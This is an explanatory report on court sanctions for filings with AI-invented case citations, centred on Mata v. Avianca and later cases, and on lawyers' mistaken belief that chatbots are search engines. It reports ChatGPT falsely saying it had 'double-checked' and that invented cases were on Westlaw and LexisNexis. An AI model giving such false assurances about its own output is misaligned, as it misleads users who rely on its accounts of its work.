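# What lawyers' explanations at sanction hearings show about mistaken beliefs about language models

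## How sanction hearings work and how chatbots differ from legal databases

Since 2023, courts in the United States and dozens of other countries have had to deal with filings that cite decisions no court ever issued. The usual source is a language model, a program that is trained on text and writes a reply piece by piece, with each piece chosen as a likely continuation of the text before it. Most people use these models through a chatbot, a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Lawyers can also buy legal research products that combine a language model with a database of cases and statutes. An invented case is a nonexistent decision that a model produced, complete with name and citation. A misdescribed case is real, but the filing cites it for something the court never said. Both are commonly called hallucinations, meaning false content that a language model presents as fact.

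A judge who finds such content in a filing often orders the lawyer to explain how it got there. These explanations, some in writing and some under oath, are a rare record of what working professionals thought the software was doing. But the lawyers face punishment, so it helps to know what a court can punish and what a lawyer could gain by choosing one explanation over another.

### From a suspect citation to a sanction

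The opponent usually notices a fake case first, because lawyers look up the other side's cases in order to answer them. Sometimes the judge finds it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes a Texas judge who sanctioned a lawyer over a brief that cited only one real case, which had come from opposing counsel.

The judge may begin by telling the lawyer to file copies of the decisions, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York airline-injury suit that made the problem famous in 2023. If that does not settle the matter, the next step is an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why they should not be punished and must describe the suspect conduct specifically. In *Mata*, Judge Castel's two-page *Order to Show Cause* (2023) listed the conduct, including citing non-existent cases and filing copies of them, and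 named the legal powers under which he might impose a penalty. He gave the lawyers a week to respond in writing and confirmed a hearing six days after that deadline, at which any live witnesses would face cross-examination.

Other courts decide from written responses. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did so in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, as its chief judge, Elrod (2026), recounts. In December 2025 the court sent a lawyer a list of 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements from her reply brief, and asked whether and how she had verified them. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not find this credible and asked her five more questions, including one directly about AI, which she then admitted using. Two months after the first order, the court told her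 to pay $2,500. Elrod added that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction.

### What the signer certifies, and why belief matters

The main rule in federal trial courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, motion and other paper; a party without a lawyer signs personally (text reproduced in Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). Whoever presents the paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This applies even if a colleague or a machine wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided after the hearing, Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. He also held that the duty continues after filing,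 so a lawyer who keeps defending a paper after learning that its cases are false can break the rule again.

The lawyer's state of mind matters more when the judge starts the proceedings than when an opponent does. Under the case law that Castel applied, an opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the court can punish an objectively unreasonable statement even if the lawyer sincerely believed it. When the judge starts the proceedings, the lawyer gets no such grace period, and the court must find bad faith, meaning that the lawyer acted knowingly or deliberately avoided the truth. The court must also find bad faith to impose sanctions under its inherent power, which is its general authority to punish abuse of its own process.

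Deliberate avoidance here means that the lawyer was aware of a high probability that the cases were false and avoided confirming it. A lawyer who believed the cases were real does not meet this definition, even if the belief was foolish. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," Castel wrote of one of the lawyers before him, but he found that this lawyer had gone further. Saying "I thought the tool was searching a database" is therefore a partial defence. It cannot excuse a failure to check, but it can persuade the court that the lawyer was careless rather than dishonest. So judges ask in some detail what lawyers believed, and lawyers have a motive to report an innocent belief.

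### How many cases there are

The fullest public count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began in April 2025. He includes a case when a court or tribunal has discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and has found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, but Charlotin uses his own judgment to include some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

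In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reported 2,203 matters in the database, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, or about 42%, a party had cited a real authority for a point that it did not support. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 by 23 November. American entries rose from 11 for 2023 to 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July (Langham, 2026).

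The number of cases may have stopped rising. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but a ruling can come months after the filing it concerns, and cases found late can still raise the counts for recent quarters. The counts would also fall if judges grew tired of writing about these incidents.

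Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Among the lawyers' entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. In 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, roughly four in five, the tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified", which makes it harder to compare a lawyer's belief with what the software did.

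UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the record includes only false citations that someone caught and a court reported. For a rough comparison with science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint servers stopped only a fraction of them. Courts probably catch a larger share because the opposing side has a reason to check a filing, but how much larger is unknown.

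### The parts of a citation

A US case citation identifies where a case is printed by giving a volume number, an abbreviation of the book's title and a page number, according to the Georgetown Law Library. The best-known invented citation, from *Mata*, gives the case name as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and its location as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The names are the parties. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter, which covers the federal appeals courts, as West Texas A&M University's *Legal Citations* explains. The opinion should begin on page 1339 of volume 925. The brackets give the court, here the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. A decision that appears in no printed reporter can have a database number instead, such as "2019 WL 4639462", where WL means Westlaw, one of the two big subscription databases.

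A false citation can look exactly like a true one until somebody tries to find the case, because the form is easy to get right. Parties have ordinary names, volume numbers run into the hundreds, and there are only so many courts and reporters. A citation also has nothing like the check digit in a credit card number, which lets a machine reject most mistyped numbers without looking anything up.

Looking up a citation takes about a minute. *How to Find a Case with the Citation*, a law library guide by Dingledy, covers both the printed volumes and online databases, where the reader enters the volume, reporter and page. Westlaw and Lexis charge for this, but Google Scholar and CourtListener are free. Castel found that the citation given for *Varghese* leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a different court's decision that starts 48 pages before the cited page.

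A look-up like this exposes a made-up citation, or a made-up case name attached to a real one. It doesn't catch a made-up quotation or holding (the point of law on which the court decided) attributed to a real case, because the citation leads to the right opinion. Only someone who reads the opinion will find the error. The *Fletcher* brief, for instance, cited a 1983 decision as reversing a sanctions award that the court had actually affirmed. Elrod observes that hallucinations now often take this form, which is harder to recognise than a fake case.

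### One request through three systems

Suppose a lawyer needs support for some point, X, and types "find me a case holding X".

A legal database stores the texts of opinions. Its software matches the lawyer's request against an index and returns existing records. If no court has held X, the lawyer gets an empty list or a list of cases about something else, and either result is informative. Databases can still contain false records. UNC Law Library recalls that in June 2023 both Westlaw and Lexis added the full text of the invented *Varghese* opinion because the judge in *Mata* had attached it to his ruling as a cautionary exhibit. The publishers removed the text within days. Even this false record could be traced to a document that a court had issued.

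A chatbot without retrieval, the step of fetching real documents and giving them to the model before it answers, has no store of judicial opinions to consult. Training has only made it very good at predicting how legal text continues. If asked for a case holding X, it may write that courts have held X, followed by the word "See". The most likely continuation is then a party's name, "v.", another name, a volume number, a reporter and a page. For a famous decision, these pieces tend to be correct because the same string recurs throughout the training text. For an obscure point, there may be no such string, and the model assembles one from pieces that often appear together, such as an airline as defendant if the question concerned a flight, and a plausible court.

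The process is the same in both cases, and it includes no look-up that could come back empty. The model writes "I know of no such case" only when that sentence is a likely continuation. Kalai and colleagues, whose account Demir takes up, argue that training and testing make such an answer less likely, because under the usual scoring a model does better by always guessing than by expressing uncertainty.

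With retrieval, the software first runs a search and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them. Legal research products work this way. Many chatbots now do too for some requests but answer others from training alone, so a user may not know which method produced a given answer. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent a case, but the model still generates text the same way. If the search returns a case that mentions X only as the losing side's argument, the model can still report X as the holding.

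Demir tested a similar situation by giving each model a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, five candidate holdings, and a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They ran at low reasoning settings and several were small, cheap models, so the rates may not carry over to the best legal products. In an evaluation that Demir cites, those products also made errors, on 17% to 33% of queries.

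The checks a lawyer ought to make depend on the tool. With a database result, the lawyer needs to check whether the case is relevant and whether a later court overruled it. If the answer came from a model with retrieval, the lawyer also needs to compare it with the opinion itself. If a chatbot answered from training alone, the lawyer first needs to check whether the case exists.

Which of these checks a lawyer makes depends on their mental model of the tool, the picture of how it works that they use to predict what it can and cannot do. A lawyer who pictures a database has never needed to check whether a case exists. If they assume a chatbot works the same way, that check seems like a waste of time, even though it is the only one that would have caught the error.

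This makes a mistaken belief about the software worse than a lack of knowledge. A lawyer who does not know whether a chatbot's citations are reliable can recognize that and take a minute to check them. A lawyer with a mistaken belief does not see that anything is missing, and tends to interpret later evidence to fit the belief. If a search for a case finds nothing, the lawyer may assume that the free website lacks it, and may take a notice that the tool can make mistakes to mean that it might cite an outdated case. Different mistaken beliefs also lead lawyers to skip different checks. For example, a lawyer who believes that the software only corrected the grammar has no reason to reread citations that were correct in the original draft.

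## Believing ChatGPT was a search engine

*Mata v. Avianca* is an unusually well-documented example of a lawyer who mistook a chatbot for a kind of database. The court file contains his prompts, sworn statements and testimony. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) draws 51 numbered findings of fact from this material.

### A firm with little access to federal cases

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued the airline, Avianca, in July 2020, but its bankruptcy froze that suit, and his lawyers filed a new one in February 2022. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the new suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit for suing. Mata's lawyers therefore wanted cases holding that a defendant's bankruptcy tolls the limit, pausing it while the bankruptcy lasts.

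Steven Schwartz did the research. He had spent about 30 years on injury and workers' compensation claims, almost all in New York's state courts and agencies. He could not appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Their firm subscribed to the research database Fastcase, not Westlaw or Lexis, which cost much more. According to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief filed for Schwartz and the firm, a billing error had cut off the firm's access to its federal database. Schwartz could still open some federal decisions but could not run full searches for them.

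He tried Google next, according to Lee's live notes from the courtroom in *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases Now Sanctions Hearing*. Then he thought of ChatGPT, which he knew about from news articles and his college-aged children. Castel found that he had not used it before. His lawyers said he had never used it for legal research but had tried it once or twice for leisure when his children showed it to him.

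At the hearing, Schwartz said he had falsely assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". Weiser and Schweber (2023) report in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, their New York Times article on the hearing, that he also believed it had greater reach than standard databases. A lawyer who believes this expects some of the cases ChatGPT returns to be missing from those databases, so failing to find a case there gives him little reason to doubt that it exists.

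### From "argue that" to "show me more cases"

Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. The reply described the treaty and the bankruptcy freeze in general terms, with a remark that the answer depends on the country where the passenger sues. Castel notes that courts have generally read the treaty as intended to create one uniform time limit. The reply concluded, as Schwartz had asked, that bankruptcy tolls the limit, and cited no cases.

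He then asked ChatGPT for cases, with prompts that included "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases", "show me more cases" and "give me some cases". In response to the first, ChatGPT gave him three cases with citations, summaries and long, very favourable quotations. When he asked to see a particular decision, ChatGPT began its reply with "Certainly!" and gave what it labelled a brief excerpt.

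Maulsby and colleagues rightly argue that this is how a lawyer works with a standard database. He started with a broad question, narrowed it, and asked for more results. But "show me more cases" works differently in the two systems. A database returns the next page of results, if there is one. A chatbot without retrieval can only continue the conversation, and when the conversation already contains three airline cases on bankruptcy and time limits, a fourth is a very likely continuation.

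Someone who searches a database only for favourable decisions gets a one-sided selection of real decisions. Schwartz's prompts specified the holding he wanted, and ChatGPT generated opinions to match. According to Lee's notes of the hearing, Castel pressed Schwartz on whether he had asked what the law was or only for a case to support him.

Six decisions in the resulting brief did not exist. Schwartz (2023) lists them in *Affidavit*, his first sworn statement: *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, *Estate of Durden v. KLM* and *Miller v. United Airlines*. Three have federal citations, and the others supposedly came from state appeals courts in Illinois, Texas and Georgia. LoDuca signed the brief on 1 March 2023 after reading it for style, without opening any of the cases.

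ChatGPT's homepage carried a notice that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Schwartz's lawyers replied that one could say the same of virtually any web search. This is a weak legal excuse, but it probably describes how someone who thinks he is using a search engine would read the notice. When the lawyers put his questions to ChatGPT again in June, the answers included substantial disclaimers that he had not seen.

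### How Schwartz explained the missing cases

Over the next two months Schwartz received one warning after another. The responses below come from his testimony and sworn statements.

| Date in 2023 | What Schwartz learned | How he responded |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March or before 25 April (his testimony leaves this unclear) | He entered the *Varghese* citation online and found nothing | Used the case anyway |
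| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of the cited cases | Thought "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" |
| 11 and 12 April | Castel ordered copies of nine decisions | Understood that the court had looked and failed; asked ChatGPT for the texts |
| 25 April | He could not find *Zicherman*, a case that *Varghese* cites | Drafted an affidavit reporting this, with no explanation, and attached the other eight |
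| 4 May | Castel's order to show cause stated that six of the decisions appeared to be fake | Concluded that the program's search had a serious flaw |
| 25 May | | Admitted in a filed affidavit that the cases came from ChatGPT |

When asked about Avianca's brief, Schwartz recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." All three are guesses about where the case might be. A search engine may rank results badly or return an outdated page, but it doesn't return a page that nobody wrote. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine will therefore take a citation on the screen as proof that the decision exists, and assume that anyone who can't find it looked in the wrong place. Schwartz also had reason to doubt his other search tools, because his Fastcase account did not work properly and, according to Lee's notes, he thought some cases could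 not be found on Google.

The explanation became harder to defend as other people also failed to find the cases. By mid-April, it required believing that ChatGPT had federal appeals decisions that neither Avianca's lawyers nor a federal judge could obtain.

The theory that *Varghese* was unpublished also clashed with its citation. An unpublished decision is one that the court did not send to the printed reporters, while "925 F.3d 1339" refers to a printed book. When Castel raised this, Schwartz testified that he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe that a litigator of 30 years could think so, and Schwartz soon agreed that it meant the Federal Reporter. The theory depended on the mistaken reading, because someone who knew that *Varghese* was supposed to be in a printed book could not also think that it was unpublished.

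When Schwartz checked the citations, he found two of the eight decisions on Fastcase, *Ehrlich v. American Airlines*, from New Jersey, and *In re Air Crash Disaster Near New Orleans*, from the Fifth Circuit. To him this would have looked like evidence that ChatGPT found real cases and that he just couldn't access the others. But a language model also gets some citations right, so finding two of eight does not distinguish a search engine from a text generator. Finding the Fifth Circuit case should have worried him, because it showed that his defective account could still open a federal appeals decision. The brief also misdescribed both cases. Castel found that, apart from two other authorities, the real decisions in the brief did not support the points for which Schwartz cited them. Schwartz's lawyers date the Fastcase printouts to April, so these results may have played no part in the original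 filing.

In his second sworn statement, dated 6 June, Schwartz wrote that after the order of 4 May he realised there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects of the ChatGPT program". The version he used had no search function. Later in the statement he wrote that ChatGPT had simply been responding to language prompts without regard for truth, which is close to correct. So a month after the order, and with lawyers helping him, he was still using the mistaken description alongside the more accurate one.

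### What the invented opinions looked like

When the March brief was filed, Schwartz had only summaries and excerpts from ChatGPT. In April he asked it for copies of the cases, and the longer texts it gave him contained mistakes that a reader with no legal training could have spotted.

*Varghese* starts as a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese. It then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. Anish files for one type of bankruptcy, but the text later refers to a different type without explanation, and it stops without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Six of the decisions cited in *Varghese* do not exist or do not exist as cited, and another is a real decision about sanctions against lawyers under Rule 11.

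*Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to the 1991 crash of a plane flying from Denver to Colorado Springs. It mentions a 1992 bankruptcy petition by United Airlines, of which Castel found no public record, and breaks off after two paragraphs. *Petersen* is attributed to a judge in Washington, D.C., but discusses the state courts of Washington. It also supports its conclusion by quoting *Petersen v. Iran Air* as precedent, though a court can't cite the decision it is still writing. A language model can easily produce such a citation, because a legal proposition in quotation marks usually has a citation after it, and the citation to *Petersen* was already in the conversation.

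Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine also gave him an explanation for these oddities. When Castel confronted him with the contradictions in *Varghese*, he answered, in Lee's notes, "I just thought it was excerpts". Databases do show excerpts with text missing between them, and a reader who expects gaps will not be surprised when the story jumps. In the affidavit he drafted for LoDuca in April, Schwartz described the copies as "only what is made available by online database".

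His lawyers correctly pointed out that the texts also had captions, docket numbers and the names of real judges. By Lee's account, Schwartz testified that he had looked up the judge. That sort of look-up would have reassured him, because two of the three judges named in *Varghese* do sit on the Eleventh Circuit. Checking the court's own records would have given him reason to doubt the case. The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk told Castel that no Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

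### What Castel accepted and what he rejected

Schwartz swore that until the order of 4 May he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could produce several fictitious cases. Castel rejected this claim as "highly dubious". By 4 May, Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood that the court could not find the cases, and had failed to find either *Varghese* or *Zicherman* himself.

Castel's ruling reports Schwartz's testimony that he believed ChatGPT was a search engine, and does not dispute it. Castel found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because his April affidavit did not disclose his failed search for *Varghese* or his use of ChatGPT. He also held two later statements against Schwartz. In his May affidavit, Schwartz claimed to have used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but he conceded at the hearing that it had been his research, not a supplement to it. He also gave conflicting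 accounts of when and why he had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

Schwartz probably did start out believing that ChatGPT was a search engine, though it is much less certain how long he believed this after 15 March. In his May affidavit, he called it a "generative artificial intelligence website" and said he did not know its content could be false. The words "search engine" first entered the record in June, after he had hired lawyers, and they suited his defence. But two pieces of evidence predate the threat of sanctions. His prompts, which he wrote for his own use before anyone had questioned the cases, read like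 database queries. The phrase "online database" in his April affidavit also fits the belief, though it also conveniently let him avoid naming ChatGPT.

### Michael Cohen and Google Bard

Within months, another judge of the same court heard a very similar explanation. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, had pleaded guilty to tax evasion and other crimes and had lost his licence to practise. In November 2023 he was asking the court to end his supervised release early. Danya Perry, a lawyer who read the draft motion, suggested citing a few decisions that had granted such requests. Cohen used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to find some, and it gave him three that did not exist. He emailed them with summaries to his attorney, David Schwartz, who put them in the motion.

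Furman (2024), in *Opinion and Order*, quotes Cohen's sworn explanation that he had understood Bard to be a "super-charged search engine". According to WPR's *Michael Cohen says he unwittingly sent AI-generated fake legal cases to his attorney*, Cohen went on to say that he had repeatedly used it in other contexts to find accurate information online. Unlike Steven Schwartz, who had almost no experience with ChatGPT, Cohen was misled by his experience with Bard, because a chatbot can be right about widely discussed subjects and still invent a court decision.

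Cohen made his mistake five months after the *Mata* ruling, which newspapers had covered heavily. He said in his statement that he did not realise Bard was a generative text service "like Chat-GPT". Perhaps he had heard that ChatGPT invents cases but did not connect this with a product from Google, a company known for search. His wording is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since he wrote the statement afterwards.

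Cohen also said that he had no Westlaw account and trusted his attorney to vet the suggestions. The attorney thought that Perry had supplied the cases and, because of her reputation, did not look them up. He told Furman that he would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen. The government's lawyers also missed the problem when they opposed the motion. Perry found it when she took over the case and tried to verify the citations.

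Furman found it "surprising", given the press coverage, that Cohen believed Bard was a search engine. He cited an article from Bard's launch whose headline reported Google's statement that Bard was not a search engine. The article also described the pop-ups and standing notice warning users that Bard's answers might be wrong. Furman still accepted Cohen's account. He reasoned that it would have been "downright irrational" for Cohen to give his attorney cases he knew were fake, since the attorney, the government or the court would probably discover them and Cohen would suffer for it. As a client without a law licence, Cohen was entitled to rely on his attorney. Furman called the attorney's conduct negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but found no bad faith and sanctioned neither man.

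The two outcomes differ mainly because of what happened after the mistake. Nothing tested Cohen's belief between his emails and the filing of the motion, and his attorney first heard of the problem from the order to show cause. Schwartz in *Mata* had several chances to correct himself but kept defending the cases. The invented decisions in *Cohen* were also less conspicuous because they supported an uncontroversial point, that courts sometimes grant early release. Perry later cited many real cases for the same point.

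### Chatbots that do search

Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine was false in early 2023, but not absurd. In February, the month of his research, Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine, as Weiser and Schweber note. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT a browsing mode and then, on 31 October 2024, a full search feature. KPBS's *OpenAI is rolling out a web search feature for ChatGPT* (2024) described a search button below the text box, automatic searches when a question called for one, and links to sources. In 2026 ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, both routinely search the web to answer questions, so a lawyer who calls either one a search engine is now right some of the time.

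Chatbots with web search do not search every time. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question "would benefit from current information". Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* gives a similar rule for Claude. In the newest version of the product, users cannot switch search on or off, and Claude searches "when it helps". Anthropic's developer documentation lists requests that Claude answers without searching, such as those for established facts, creative writing and brainstorming, because they draw on "stable knowledge".

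None of these pages covers how a chatbot should treat a request for case law. A question about a recent ruling plainly needs current information, but a question about what courts held in 1999 may not seem to. A prompt that begins with "argue that" looks more like a writing task than a request to look something up. A chatbot today could plausibly answer Schwartz's opening prompt from training alone, although OpenAI and Anthropic could change the rule at any time, and a different model might apply it differently.

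Employers can also affect whether search is available. On Claude's team and enterprise plans, an account owner must turn search on before anyone can use it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, search depends on the workspace's settings and, where available, each person's role. A lawyer could therefore have search at home but not at the office, in what looks like the same product.

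Users can usually tell when a chatbot has searched the web. Claude displays an indicator while it searches, and its answer then includes citations with links. ChatGPT's answers "may include citations" after a search, and a Sources button, when available, lists the pages. Users can also start a search themselves by choosing Search from ChatGPT's tools menu or by writing "search the web" in a prompt to Claude. But the signs of a search are easy to overlook, because an answer written without one appears in the same window, in the same confident prose, and may differ only in lacking links. Somebody who assumes that the tool always searches has no reason to look for them.

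Even when ChatGPT does search the web, it differs from a legal database in several ways. It typically rewrites the user's question into one or more queries, rather than the lawyer choosing the search terms, as he would on Fastcase, and sends them to outside search companies. The search covers web pages, and a page about a decision, such as a law firm's blog post, may be easier to find than the decision itself. The web also contains invented cases, including the *Varghese* opinion that Castel attached to his ruling.

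When a chatbot's search finds nothing useful, it still writes a reply, and whether the reply mentions the failed search depends on the model. A link shows only that a page exists. OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and tells users to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

A lawyer can therefore check a case by opening its link. If the link opens the opinion on a court's website or in a free database such as CourtListener, the case exists, and the lawyer can read the opinion to check the chatbot's account of the holding. If there is no link, or it leads only to someone's description of the case, the lawyer still hasn't verified the case, just as Schwartz hadn't verified *Varghese*.

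## Asking a chatbot whether its cases are real

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. He filed screenshots of the conversation with his affidavit of 25 May 2023, and Castel reproduced them at the end of his ruling. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that went wrong, has a transcription.

Schwartz first asked, "Is varghese a real case". ChatGPT answered yes and repeated the citation. When he asked "What is your source", ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier" and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and is on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Finally, he asked whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them in the same two databases.

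ChatGPT had no search function, so it could not have double-checked anything. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) explains the statement that it had as another likely continuation of the text. People who are asked "are you sure?" often reply that they have double-checked, and the training text probably contains many such exchanges. The answer about the source has a similar explanation. A real case would be in Westlaw and LexisNexis, so their names fit the question whether or not the case exists.

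### Two sworn accounts of the same answers

In the affidavit of 25 May, Schwartz swore that ChatGPT had supplied the cases, had "provided its legal source" and had "assured the reliability of its content". He attached the screenshots but did not say when he had asked the questions. He also said he had relied on a source that "has revealed itself to be unreliable". Most readers would conclude that he got the assurance before he filed. Castel thought the affidavit "strongly suggested" that Schwartz had asked before the March brief or before the April affidavit that attached the copies.

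On 6 June he gave a different account. He swore that Castel's order of 4 May had given him his first doubts, which led him to question ChatGPT. He said he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and that ChatGPT's answer confirmed his "suspicion" that it was responding to prompts "without regard for the truth". By then, he added, the cases were already before the court.

If he asked before 25 April, he already had doubts when he gave the court copies of the cases, because someone who trusts a search engine does not ask it whether its results exist. That would contradict his claim that he "could not fathom" such a fabrication until May. If he asked after 4 May, the answers cannot explain anything he filed in March or April. It would also mean that the answer he presented as an assurance in his first affidavit had made him more suspicious.

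Castel did not decide when Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. He counted the contradiction between Schwartz's two accounts as evidence of bad faith, since Schwartz gave both under oath and after the court had raised the possibility of sanctions. This seems fair. The date determined whether ChatGPT had misled Schwartz before he filed or had only told him something he no longer believed, yet he left it out of the account in which an early date would have helped him.

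In a popular version of the story, ChatGPT's confirmation that the cases were real fooled Schwartz. DeepLearning.AI's *Attorney faces disciplinary action for using ChatGPT's fictional brief*, for example, says he asked the model to verify the cases and then filed the brief. The May affidavit gave the impression that events happened in that order, but Schwartz abandoned that version twelve days later. He may have changed his account for tactical reasons, so the popular version could still be true. But *Mata* is much better evidence that ChatGPT would say its invented cases were real than that this confirmation misled a lawyer.

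Other people have seen chatbots treat invented cases as real, though not every time. Two days after the affidavit, Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it wrote a realistic one, and sometimes it replied that it could not find the case. eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025) describes a later test in which Craig Ball, a specialist in electronic evidence, asked ChatGPT about eight cases that a federal judge in Wyoming had been unable to find. ChatGPT advised him to check the official opinion or docket, but it also summarised the cases and named the judges who had supposedly decided them.

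### Checking one AI tool with another

A lawyer who suspects that a chatbot will confirm its own answers might check them with a different one. Amir Mostafavi, a Los Angeles lawyer, did something like this in an employment appeal. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Noland v. Land* (2025), he wrote first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then ran them through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

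His opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, 21 of them fabricated, though most of the cases were real. The brief quoted one real case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment, the procedure for deciding a case without a trial. *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, but confirming that the case exists would not have revealed that the quotation was fake. His opponents also missed the fabrications and seem to have learned of them from the court's order to show cause.

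The court named four tools that Mostafavi relied on, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but did not say which did the checking. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, writes that Mostafavi used ChatGPT for the drafting and the other three for the checks, and that the tools "amplified each other's fabrications". The court did not trace any quotation to a particular tool, so the later tools may have added fabrications or just failed to remove them.

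It is also unclear what kind of error Mostafavi was checking for. He told the court he had not known that generative AI often fabricates legal sources. If so, he had no reason to ask the other platforms whether the quotations were genuine, and he may have wanted them to catch typing mistakes or weak arguments. Daily Journal's *State court of appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations* apparently quotes him as saying of the finished brief, "I looked at the format, not the content". *Noland* therefore shows that a brief can go through several AI tools and still be full of false quotations, but not that those tools fail when a lawyer asks them directly about a quotation.

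The judges took Mostafavi at his word but held that his ignorance was no excuse. Newspapers had covered the problem for two years, and the State Bar of California had issued guidance on it in November 2023. The judges ordered him to pay $10,000. They chose what they called a conservative amount because he said the errors were unintentional and expressed remorse.

Steven Feldman said he had done far more checking, but the judge believed very little of it. He represented Affable Avenue, one of the sellers that the toy company Flycatcher had sued in New York for trademark infringement. His June 2025 brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla questioned him under oath that August and set out his answers in her ruling, Failla (2026), *Opinion and Order*.

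Feldman said he had found cases with Google and vLex, a research platform with some AI features. He then ran some of the arguments through vLex, used Paxton AI to check the brief's citations, and "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He thought this process had inserted the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself.

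Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases. She did not find the rest of Feldman's explanation credible, mainly because he gave several inconsistent versions, so nobody can tell whether the three rounds of checking took place. If they did, the tools either failed to catch 14 invented cases or produced some of them. Failla added that Feldman would have violated Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he cited cases without reading them.

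His next two filings had the same problem. In his response to the order to show cause, Feldman attributed a quotation to the *Mata* ruling that is not in it. The words come from an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. He said he had used another AI tool, NotebookLM, to confirm that his text matched his source material. For his next brief, he claimed to have listed every case in a spreadsheet and downloaded each one from the federal courts' records system. That brief cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, but the volume and page number it gave belong to a criminal appeal. Failla concluded that AI had generated this citation as well and that Feldman had failed to verify it.

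The judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so Feldman's client lost the case without a ruling on its arguments. Feldman could have checked his citations on Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he testified that he "didn't have the time" to go there before filing the first brief.

### How much a "yes" is worth

When a lawyer asks a chatbot whether a case it invented is real, and it answers without retrieval, the model relies on the same training as before and has no new information except the question. The conversation already contains the case's name, its citation and perhaps several paragraphs of the supposed opinion. The model is more likely to give an answer that fits this text than one that contradicts it, unless its developer has trained it to admit doubt.

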